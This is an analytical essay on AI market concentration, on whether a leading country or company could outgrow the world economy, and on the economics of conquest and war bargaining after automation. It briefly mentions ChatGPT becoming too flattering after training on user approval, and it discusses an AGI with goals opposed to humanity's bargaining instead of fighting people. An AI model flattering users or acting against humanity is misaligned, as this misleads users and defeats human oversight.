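Prices for a given level of capability fall fast. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare two OpenAI models released in 2025. OpenAI at first charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to o3. In August it released the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. Most of this fall came in June, when OpenAI cut the price of o3 to $2. The cost of a finished piece of work has probably fallen less, because newer models often use many more tokens reasoning before they answer.

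Competitors also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Twenty-one months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model, V3, and said training it cost a little over $5 million, though this excluded the cost of the research that made it possible.

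DeepSeek let anyone download V3 for free. Goldstein and Salib find that such open models usually match what the best models could do six months earlier. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index of model quality published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

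Even the top AI companies don't lead for long. In the last few years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model. At the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 53 points each, and by the end of the month Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led.

Yet Anthropic's sales grew more than sevenfold between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, even though customers could download slightly older models for free. Over half of the 500 largest American companies each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September. Businesses evidently don't see a six-month-old model as a full substitute, at least for tasks that older models couldn't do reliably. So a lead does bring in revenue, but keeping it is expensive.

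Suppose a company spends 1 unit of money training a model and earns 3 from it the next year, after the cost of running it. The model is very profitable, but if the company spends 4 that same year training a successor, it reports a loss of 1. It could report a profit by skipping the successor, but it would then fall behind within months. In the account used for conquests, training the next model is a recurring cost of holding.

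### Whether one firm will end up with the market

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra think the market could eventually tip towards a dominant firm. The first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. The published version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes fierce competition among the leading firms but still finds large economies of scale, which make each unit cheaper when a firm sells more, and economies of scope, which let one firm supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Both could concentrate the market later.

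A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, this means that

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

If training a model costs *F* and answering each query costs *c*, one firm can answer *Q* queries for *F* + *cQ*. Two firms that each train their own model spend 2*F* + *cQ* to answer the same number. One firm is always cheaper in this simple model, so the formula alone can't settle the argument. How many firms can cover their costs depends on how large *F* is compared with what customers will pay. If customers pay, in total, 12 more than it costs to answer their queries, and training costs 1, as many as twelve firms could cover their costs. If training costs 5, only two could.

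Goldstein and Salib, whose essay first circulated in November 2025, think the market is large enough for several firms. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at roughly $1 billion and of answering users' queries at $5 billion, compared with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. Korinek and Vipra give more weight to training costs and to scarce compute, data and skilled staff.

Spending in 2026 makes the barrier to entry look higher than Goldstein and Salib's figures do, since hardly any newcomer could commit to $70 billion of compute in a single year. But Anthropic needs part of that compute to serve customers, and that part grows with sales instead of being a fixed cost. The market has also grown enormously.

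The two sides also disagree about data. An early lead could reinforce itself if users' conversations help to improve a popular model. Goldstein and Salib reply that user data now matters little. Developers make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. For this, a developer needs good problems and virtual environments more than many users. Too much training on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to ChatGPT's model made it too flattering.

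This reply is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might matter again if models have to learn practical work. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and directing a person. A developer whose models already work for thousands of companies can also see many more of the models' mistakes than a newcomer can, if those companies let it use the records of that work.

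A third disagreement is about which models compete with each other. Korinek and Vipra's original claim concerned the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib include the cheaper ones that follow a few months later, and point out that customers may keep paying for several models because one writes better code and another is better at mathematics. Both claims could be true, since one or two firms might control the newest capabilities while nobody can charge much for older ones.

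Competition is strong for now. According to *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's paper, their own evidence includes firms undercutting each other on price and a new entrant that reached the top within 17 months. Akimitsu measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The use of leading models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nine firms of similar size, compared with 4,174 for the special memory that AI chips need and 8,100 for advanced chip packaging. But his figure for models is based on use, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably have a larger share of revenue than of use because many of their rivals charge little or nothing.

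Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI developers change the world but earn little from it. World output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, with yearly revenue of $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as American grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion a year. Their combined profit would be 0.06% of world output, compared with 1.8% if their margins were 30%. Their profits therefore depend mostly on whether the companies behind the leader keep up. Goldstein and Salib add that the profit developers lose to competition wouldn't necessarily go to customers, because a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take it.

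### What could make a lead last

A lead might last longer if AI did the research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to have its models build better models, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If a follower always stays six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research makes capability double every three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable. Customers would then have a much stronger reason to pay for the best model.

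But the follower can automate its research too, and if several companies succeed at about the same time, competition could still pass most of the benefit to customers. Anthropic's warning suggests it sees automated research partly as a way to keep up. A lead would become far more valuable if the leader's research accelerated so much that nobody could follow. At the extreme, the company might outgrow the rest of the world.

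A developer could also protect its lead by obtaining so much computing power that others couldn't train comparable models. Long contracts give Anthropic some of this protection. If it has agreed to pay 100 for computing power and a shortage raises the market price to 150, it can train and run models more cheaply than a newcomer. But if the price falls to 60, Anthropic still has to pay 100, and the newcomer has the advantage.

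Companies that own data centres are in a stronger position than the developers that rent them, because they can raise the price when a contract ends, and two of them, Google and Microsoft, also have their own models. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's findings, warns that developers will have growing incentives to combine with their suppliers and with the makers of products that use AI. A combined company would give up less of its profit to a supplier, but its owners would first have to pay for the supplier.

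A developer could also use its models to run businesses. Suppose a model costs 5 to run and does legal work worth 100 to a client, while a competing model sells for 8. The developer can earn about 3 by selling access. If it opens a law firm instead, it might charge the client 70 and keep 65. That works only until other law firms can buy a nearly equal model for 8, because they will then cut their fees too.

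Running many businesses used to be difficult because head office didn't know enough about each one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could change this by recording what local managers know and by processing far more information than any executive could. In their model, central ownership is better whenever

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Here *λ* measures how much more a local manager's effort is worth when head office directs all the assets together, and *α* is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could obtain alone. If *α* is 0.2, central ownership is better once coordination makes the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. The condition applies only if head office can acquire the local knowledge, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make possible. They conclude that firms will become larger and industries more concentrated. But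 a retailer or a bank that buys AI could grow in the same way, so it doesn't follow that the developers would be the ones to expand.

To keep the profit for itself, a developer would have to withhold its best model from everyone else. This would also make the model harder to copy, because competitors could not train their own models on its answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese competitors of doing. Anthropic already offers one of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations, presumably for safety. Withholding all its best models would put much of its $68 billion in yearly sales at risk, and many of the customers it lost would be companies it was now competing with. It could keep selling older models, but those would compete with free ones.

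## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Like an AI company, a country could keep its best models to itself, giving up sales now in the hope of growing faster than everyone else. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without invading anyone. He was looking for peaceful routes to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. Davidson called his conclusions tentative and set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

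### Growth that speeds up

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, which means their output rises by about the same percentage each year. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2% a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects growth to become superexponential after AGI, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Today a country can build more machines, but it can't manufacture the people to run them. If AI and robots did all the work, a country could spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output to reinvest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why this could make growth accelerate. Twice as many automated factories make twice as many goods, and if having more AIs also leads to better production methods, output more than doubles.

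Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *t* is time. The country's growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times its output, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster. Suppose world output starts at 1 and the leader produces 60% of it. When *kt* reaches 1, the leader's output is 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5, and everyone else's is 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or 0.67. The years in the table assume *k* is 0.05 a year, so the leader's growth rate starts at 3%.

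| *kt* | Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3% | 60% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 86% |
| 1.6 | 32 | 15 | 1.11 | 75% | 93% |

The others don't get poorer. Their output more than doubles, but the leader's grows 25-fold.

Soon after year 33 the leader's output would become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before it reaches such a point. The leader's share of world output depends heavily on how early growth slows. To go from 60% to 99%, the leader in the example has to grow almost 200-fold. If its growth levelled off after a tenfold increase, it would have 86%, and the others could start to catch up.

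### What economists expect

Most economists don't expect growth to accelerate much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, 69 economists typically expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. They saw a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would outperform people at many tasks and robots could do nearly all industrial jobs. Even in that case, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%. AI experts who considered the same case expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Some of the economists pointed out that power plants and factories take years to build and that firms had been slow to make good use of electricity and personal computers.

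Other forecasts are far higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, including Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's forecast of 18% a year after full automation and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 30% or more by the end of the decade. But fast growth alone isn't enough for Davidson's argument, because if every country grew at 18% a year, their shares of world output would stay the same.

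Theoretical work gives some support to the idea that growth could keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds automated research. New ideas take more and more effort to find, but better technology helps research in other fields and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

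The economists in the survey forecast modest growth even with very capable robots, so any doubts they have about AI automating so much so soon can't explain the whole disagreement. They expect something else to remain scarce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

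### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's equation assumes that each country grows entirely by its own efforts. Countries that trade heavily are closer to a single economy, so he argues that the largest trading bloc would grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, the equation implies that the American share would fall below 5% by the time *kt* reached 1.2.

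A leading country therefore needs more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead, which would give it a strong position in trade negotiations.

Davidson thinks AI might let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and if that ratio also rose eightfold, America would produce 72% of world output. The same calculation puts China's share at two thirds. The comparison with Britain isn't strong evidence, because a country with 1% of world output has far more room to multiply its share than one with 25%, and Britain's rise took four centuries.

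A bloc of allies could start with a majority. Davidson's rough figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without foreign suppliers, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut output everywhere to a third, the leader would still have more than half of world output. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. He adds that if output were doubling every year or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss.

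His first reply depends on both sides losing equally. If the leader loses three quarters of its 60 and the others lose half of their 40, the leader has 15 and the others have 20, so the others can then outgrow the leader. Brooks and Vagle's estimates for China suggest that losses from a break in trade can be very unequal.

His point about speed also holds only after growth has accelerated. In his equation, cutting an economy's output to a third also cuts its growth rate to a third. An economy growing at 3% would slow to 1% and take about 67 years to regain its old size, even though its growth would speed up as it recovered.

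### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Other countries can copy discoveries that the country at the frontier has to make itself. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology.

AI has been hard to keep secret. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also learn from the answers of any model on sale, and take apart the robots and chips they buy.

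The leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad. Each company would want to sell, because it would keep all the revenue while the country as a whole bore most of the damage to the national lead. Many Americans would also object to making themselves and friendly democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. Davidson thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the group most likely to try to outgrow the others, and it could extend the existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the government might also try.

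A country that outgrew the rest of the world would have a larger share of world output, but it might never be richer as a result. Suppose that with open trade world output eventually reaches 1,000 and the leader produces 40% of it, or 400. If the leader blocks the spread of technology, it might produce 90% of a world output of 600, or 540. But if losing trade and foreign inventions held world output to 400, the leader's 90% would be only 360. Davidson accepts that blocking would make the leader poorer at first, and perhaps permanently.

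### The German factory

Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread because AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, German workers could use instructions from an American AI system to build much better robots with their existing machines.

How much each side earned would depend on competition between AI companies. Suppose a German factory earns 100 a year by itself and 300 with American AI that costs 10 to run. If only one company can supply the AI, it can charge almost 200, and the factory's owners gain almost nothing. If several companies offer equally good AI, they bid the price down towards 10, and the owners keep about 190 of the extra 200.

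In both cases the robots are in Germany, so the German government can tax the factory. The robots could also build the next generation of robots there. So America could lead the world in AI while most of the growth in physical production took place elsewhere.

American companies could avoid this by buying the factories, and Davidson asks whether they might eventually own most of the world's physical capital. But the sellers would know what AI could do for a factory and would raise their prices, unless a single AI company could refuse to work with them.

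Competition might also be weaker than the example assumes, because a few companies advised by very capable AI could find ways to avoid undercutting each other. However, some foreign firms would be hard to replace. In Davidson's example, ASML could wait a few months for a second AI company to catch up instead of accepting a bad offer from the first.

### How long a lead has to last

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks copying would be much less of a problem for the leader. People take months to buy a product, dissect it and work out how to make it. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold but the people copying it work no faster, the product will be obsolete by the time they finish. At that speed, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets instead of thousands of employees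 who might talk. Kokotajlo concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start, perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). AI could go from roughly human ability to far above it in a few months.

Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. It might be worse than the leader's, but it would be copying things that already existed, which is easier than inventing them. Followers might even be able to rent the leader's AI if several companies were selling it. Kokotajlo thought AI six months behind would be far too slow to help, and Davidson agreed that this was plausible while AI was rapidly improving its own software. But he expected that phase to end. The followers would then get AI about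 as good as the leader's, and they might still have years of industrial growth in which to catch up.

Much therefore depends on how fast factories and robots can multiply while the leader is ahead. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings), and only its share of that capital grows for six months.

| Time the leader's capital takes to double | Growth in six months | Leader's share afterwards |
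|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 32% |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 57% |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 96% |

How much a six-month lead in software would help a country depends on how quickly its factories could double. The lead would matter little if doubling took a year, but it would be overwhelming if doubling took a month. Nobody knows which is more realistic, and a rough calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* falls in between. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it would bring in $225,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months. But returns would fall as robots became more common and pushed down the price of the work they do.

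### The precedent

If 51 out of 100 people with equal shares of output can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson thinks people might take the risk anyway, as the members of a coup do, or might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. He is more persuaded by two other replies. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold a bloc together after it has outgrown its rivals. Also, if the leader is a single country, its government can stop any part from breaking away.

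The reply about government doesn't apply to a bloc of the United States and its allies, which has no common government. By Davidson's figures, the United States would start with almost exactly half of the bloc's output. If AI raised that share even slightly, the United States could then outgrow its partners, so the partners would have good reason to ask for guarantees while the United States still needed them.

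The leader might also be unable to give orders to every country it had outgrown. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that America's economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but America can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but he thought such a large technological lead would probably make it possible to disable those weapons eventually. Until then, nuclear weapons would limit what the leader could extract from such countries, though not what it could earn at home.

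### Countries that adopt AI late

The same delay leaves a country further behind when growth is fast. If two countries start out equally rich and one then follows the other's path ten years behind, the follower has 82% of the leader's income when the leader grows at 2% a year. At Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18%, the follower has 19%. Davidson applies the same reasoning to large economies. An economy that is 50% bigger than another is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If it keeps that 14-year lead until output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

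Poor countries have reasons to automate later than rich ones. A robot that costs $20,000 a year to own and run saves money where it replaces a worker who earns $50,000, but loses money where the worker earns $3,000. Poor countries also have less reliable electricity and pay more to borrow. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner than before, but that rich countries have pulled further ahead in how intensively they use them.

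Poor countries may also have little to bargain with, whereas German manufacturers, for example, have machines that an AI company would want to use. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) considers a future in which an almost fully automated economy needs neither the labour nor the resources of poorer regions. Colonial rulers exploited people because they needed their work, but in this future richer countries could ignore the people in poorer regions. In the paper's more hopeful scenario, cheap AI brings medical, educational and planning advice to places that have never had enough experts.

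Forecasters expect something milder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from the summer of 2026, the median expert thought that rapid AI progress would raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% to 5% a year by 2050. Growth in developing economies, which was 4.4% in 2025, would rise to about 6%. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual way out of poverty. But on these forecasts, developing economies as a group would still grow slightly faster than advanced ones.

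The country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions shifted power towards countries that could spread a new technology through their whole economy. This pattern might favour China, which has an enormous manufacturing sector, even if American companies kept the best models. Those who expect rapid change reply that AI could overcome the obstacles to its own adoption, in which case earlier revolutions would be a poor guide.

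### Resources in space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would give humanity over a billion times as much energy as it uses now.

Davidson isn't sure that this would help a country become dominant. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised how much was at stake. It would need an advantage that let it take nearly everything by arriving first, or it would have to convince the others that it would leave them alone afterwards.

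He is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. If America reached 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead, its share would fall once it ran out of things to invent and other countries caught up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, equal technology wouldn't make the other countries equally rich.

Taking territory in space would cost unusually little compared with conquering a country, because nobody lives there to resist or emigrate and there are no factories to destroy. Most of the cost would be in getting there and keeping rivals away. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a country that far ahead might ignore it.

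### One company

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also have to keep the government from breaking it up. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up.

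AI alone wouldn't be enough, because making physical goods takes factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times its yearly output. No company could buy more than a small part of that, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them, a little more than everything Anthropic has committed to spend on purchases and leases, the stock would have to double nine times to pass the rest of the world's:

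$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

If the company's monopoly lasted another nine months, its capital would have to double every month to catch up with the rest of the world's. Davidson guessed that soon after AGI capital would take about a year to double, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. The rest of the world's capital would grow too. If it doubled in a year, it would reach about $670 trillion after nine months, which is more than the company would have even if its own capital doubled every month.

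He later decided that the nine months should start later than he had first assumed, once AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, because by then it would be much better at designing robots. He now thinks the company is more likely to succeed than he first did, but that it would still probably fail. Any government that could still act would have a strong reason to step in, since a company whose factories doubled every month could soon make more weapons than the government could.

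## Annexing territory when machines do the work

Davidson looked for ways to dominate the world economy without invading anyone. But AGI might also make invasion more profitable, because an invader could take the machines and the land and wouldn't need the people who now do the work.

Conquest was very profitable when most wealth came from land. The historian Richard Saller estimated that three centuries of building roads and irrigation raised output per head in the Roman Empire by perhaps 25%. Conquest over a similar period raised the number of people under Roman rule from about 5 million to over 60 million, and total output grew roughly in proportion. The Industrial Revolution made investment at home far more profitable and led to weapons that destroyed much of what armies were fighting for.

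### The Mexico thought experiment

The economist Garett Jones suggested that superintelligent AI might leave people alone, since powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones. A reply to him compared the United States and Mexico before and after AGI. Most of what Mexico produces today comes from the work of its people. The American army could probably defeat Mexico's, but the United States would then have to make some 130 million people work for it and would lose a major trading partner, so it does better by buying what Mexicans make.

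After AGI, an employer would pay a person no more than it costs to run an AI system that does the same job. Mexicans would then live mainly off their property, which an invader could seize directly. The invader could even kill the inhabitants and replace them with copies of its own AI systems, and it would lose little of the trade it had before.

A hypothetical country has an output of 100 a year, divided among workers, owners of capital and owners of natural resources. An invader can take 15% of wages, 40% of capital income and 80% of resource income.

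| Source of income | Part the invader can take | Income today | Taken today | Income after automation | Taken after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 15% | 60 | 9 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Capital | 40% | 30 | 12 | 65 | 26 |
| Resources | 80% | 10 | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| Total | | 100 | 29 | 100 | about 51 |

The invader's takings rise by three quarters because income has moved to things that are easier to seize, even though the invader is no better at seizing any of them. These takings do not subtract the cost of the war, which AI could raise or lower, as the Persian Gulf example showed.

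### Capturing machines that still work

Capital is the largest item in the last column, but the invader gets it only if the machines still run. Their owners might erase the software from a data centre or lock every robot in the country with one command. If that left the invader with only 10% of the income from capital, its total would fall from 51 to about 31, barely more than it could take today with working factories. Natural resources, which nobody can disable this way, would make up most of the 31.

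An invader with good AI might get round this by installing new software on the captured machines. The buildings and power lines would also survive. The invader can also bribe or frighten owners into handing over the keys, just as industrialists in occupied Europe kept their factories running for Germany. But an automated factory may still depend on parts from abroad, as TSMC's factories do.

A government also has less reason to seize machines if its own machines can build more. Suppose a country can double its stock of machines every year and captures a neighbour's stock that is half the size of its own. It now has 50% more machines, which it could have built in about seven months. If the war delayed its own building by seven months, the country would gain nothing.

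### Whether labour's share would collapse

The thought experiment also assumes that people will earn very little from work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why this hasn't happened so far. Machines have needed people to run them, so each extra machine has added less than the last and made workers more valuable. For example, a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. Wages have made up roughly 60% of income for a very long time, despite the automation since 1800.

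If robots could do every job, they would not need extra people to run them. Trammell and Patel expect that nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) also finds that labour's share of output approaches zero after AGI, and that wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a lot but thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must accumulate forever. Savers will add capital only while it earns perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation. A shortage of land could push the return below that, as could rapid progress, which makes existing machines obsolete. Rapid progress would also hurt a conqueror, since captured machines would soon be out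 of date.

People might also keep paying for human involvement. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in an interview about an experiment in which buyers offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks customers may also want a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis, even if machines do the rest of the work. But he stresses that economists don't have the data to say how much people would pay for this.

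Trammell examined this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a person whose satisfaction from *K* machine-made goods and *L* human-made ones is

*u*(*K*, *L*) = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each additional one provides less. In a competitive market, a good's price is proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit of it. If *L* stays at 1, people spend about 9% of their income on human-made goods when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Labour's share therefore rises as machines make more of what people already have enough of.

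Trammell told Patel that labour's share could rise or fall, but he still expects it to fall because companies will invent new goods instead of just making more of the old ones. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would get tired of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers, but their descendants bought cars and smartphones.

The argument about conquest holds even if labour's share halves rather than vanishes, but the gain is then much smaller. With 30 going to labour, 60 to capital and 10 to resources, the invader in the example would take 36.5, compared with 29 today. It still couldn't take the other 63.5, which includes most of what people earned by serving one another.

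### Land and minerals

The example also assumes that the share of income going to natural resources triples. Trammell and Patel put this share at around 5% of world income today and see few signs that it is growing. Forethought notes that mining makes up only 1.2% of output in the United States. Resources would presumably become very valuable once solar panels and robot factories covered much of the world, but Trammell and Patel think this may be a long way off.

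| Labour / capital / resources | Taken if machines work | Taken if owners disable them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 (today) | 29 | 20 |
| 30 / 60 / 10 | 36.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 / 65 / 30 | 51 | 31 |
| 5 / 90 / 5 | 41 | 14 |

In the last row, where resources remain cheap, an invader that captures disabled machines gets less than half of what it could take from a working economy today. Full automation therefore makes conquest more rewarding if the invader can capture the machines intact or if land and minerals have become scarce, and less rewarding otherwise.

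While resources are cheap, a country can buy them rather than seize them. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people who foresee which minerals and power sites will matter could buy them, or exclusive rights to them, before others recognise their importance. Seizing resources becomes more tempting later, when the owners charge high prices.

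Buying land abroad doesn't give the buyer control of the government there, however. A government can raise taxes on a foreign-owned mine or confiscate it. A buyer who expects this will pay less, or may prefer to use force. Foreigners already own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's, according to Trammell and Patel. An invader would have to leave these foreign owners' property alone or make enemies of them too.

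### Whether others would intervene

Iraq lost Kuwait because other countries refused to buy the oil and then sent an army. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which automated mines, farms and factories make countries more self-sufficient, so trade restrains governments less and each country starts to treat its relations with the others as expendable. An embargo would then do less harm to an invader, though the countries imposing it would also lose less.

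Outsiders might have more reason to fight an invader that captured working robot factories, because it could use them to build weapons and more factories and so become more dangerous every month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that if the United States clearly started to pull away from China through peaceful growth, China might use force to stop it while it still could.

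### The case for a deal

Even when conquest would be profitable, a deal could leave both sides better off than war. The political scientist James Fearon set out this idea, known as the bargaining theory of war, in 1995, and Gartzke relied on it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to a conflict between AI systems and people, but the same model works for two countries.

Suppose they are disputing property worth 100. Country A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the property. The winner takes whatever is left, so

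A's expected gain from war = 100 × *p* × (1 − *d*)

B's expected gain from war = 100 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)

If *p* is 90% and *d* is 20%, A can expect 72 from fighting and B can expect 8. The war would destroy the other 20. Both prefer peace if A gets between 72 and 92 and B gets the rest.

A deal can therefore leave the weaker side with very little. Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize argued that even an AGI whose goals conflicted with ours would probably rather negotiate than fight, because fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. The main objection, raised by one critic, was that people could not expect to get more than the AGI would lose by defeating them, which might be too little for everyone to live on. Likewise, a government might hand over most of its country's minerals without a war.

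AI could make such deals worse for weak countries. If precise weapons and robot soldiers reduced *d* to 5%, A could expect 85.5 from war, so B could keep at most 14.5. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that automation could instead increase the damage one side can do. He thinks AI affects so many parts of the bargaining model at once that nobody can predict whether it will make war more likely.

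### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about *p*. Say A believes it has a 90% chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 60%. With *d* at 20%, A wants at least 72 and B wants at least 32, which adds up to more than the 100 there is to divide.

When a war would destroy less property, smaller misjudgements of the odds can prevent a deal. If it would destroy 20% of the property, the two sides can reach a deal as long as their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by less than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy 5%, a difference of little more than 5 points rules out a deal.

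AI also makes misjudgements more likely. Goldstein notes that a score on an AI test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and that AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Governments could demonstrate their weapons to convince each other of their strength, but Lindsay points out that many uses of military AI depend on surprise. Showing the enemy a new capability helps it prepare a defence.

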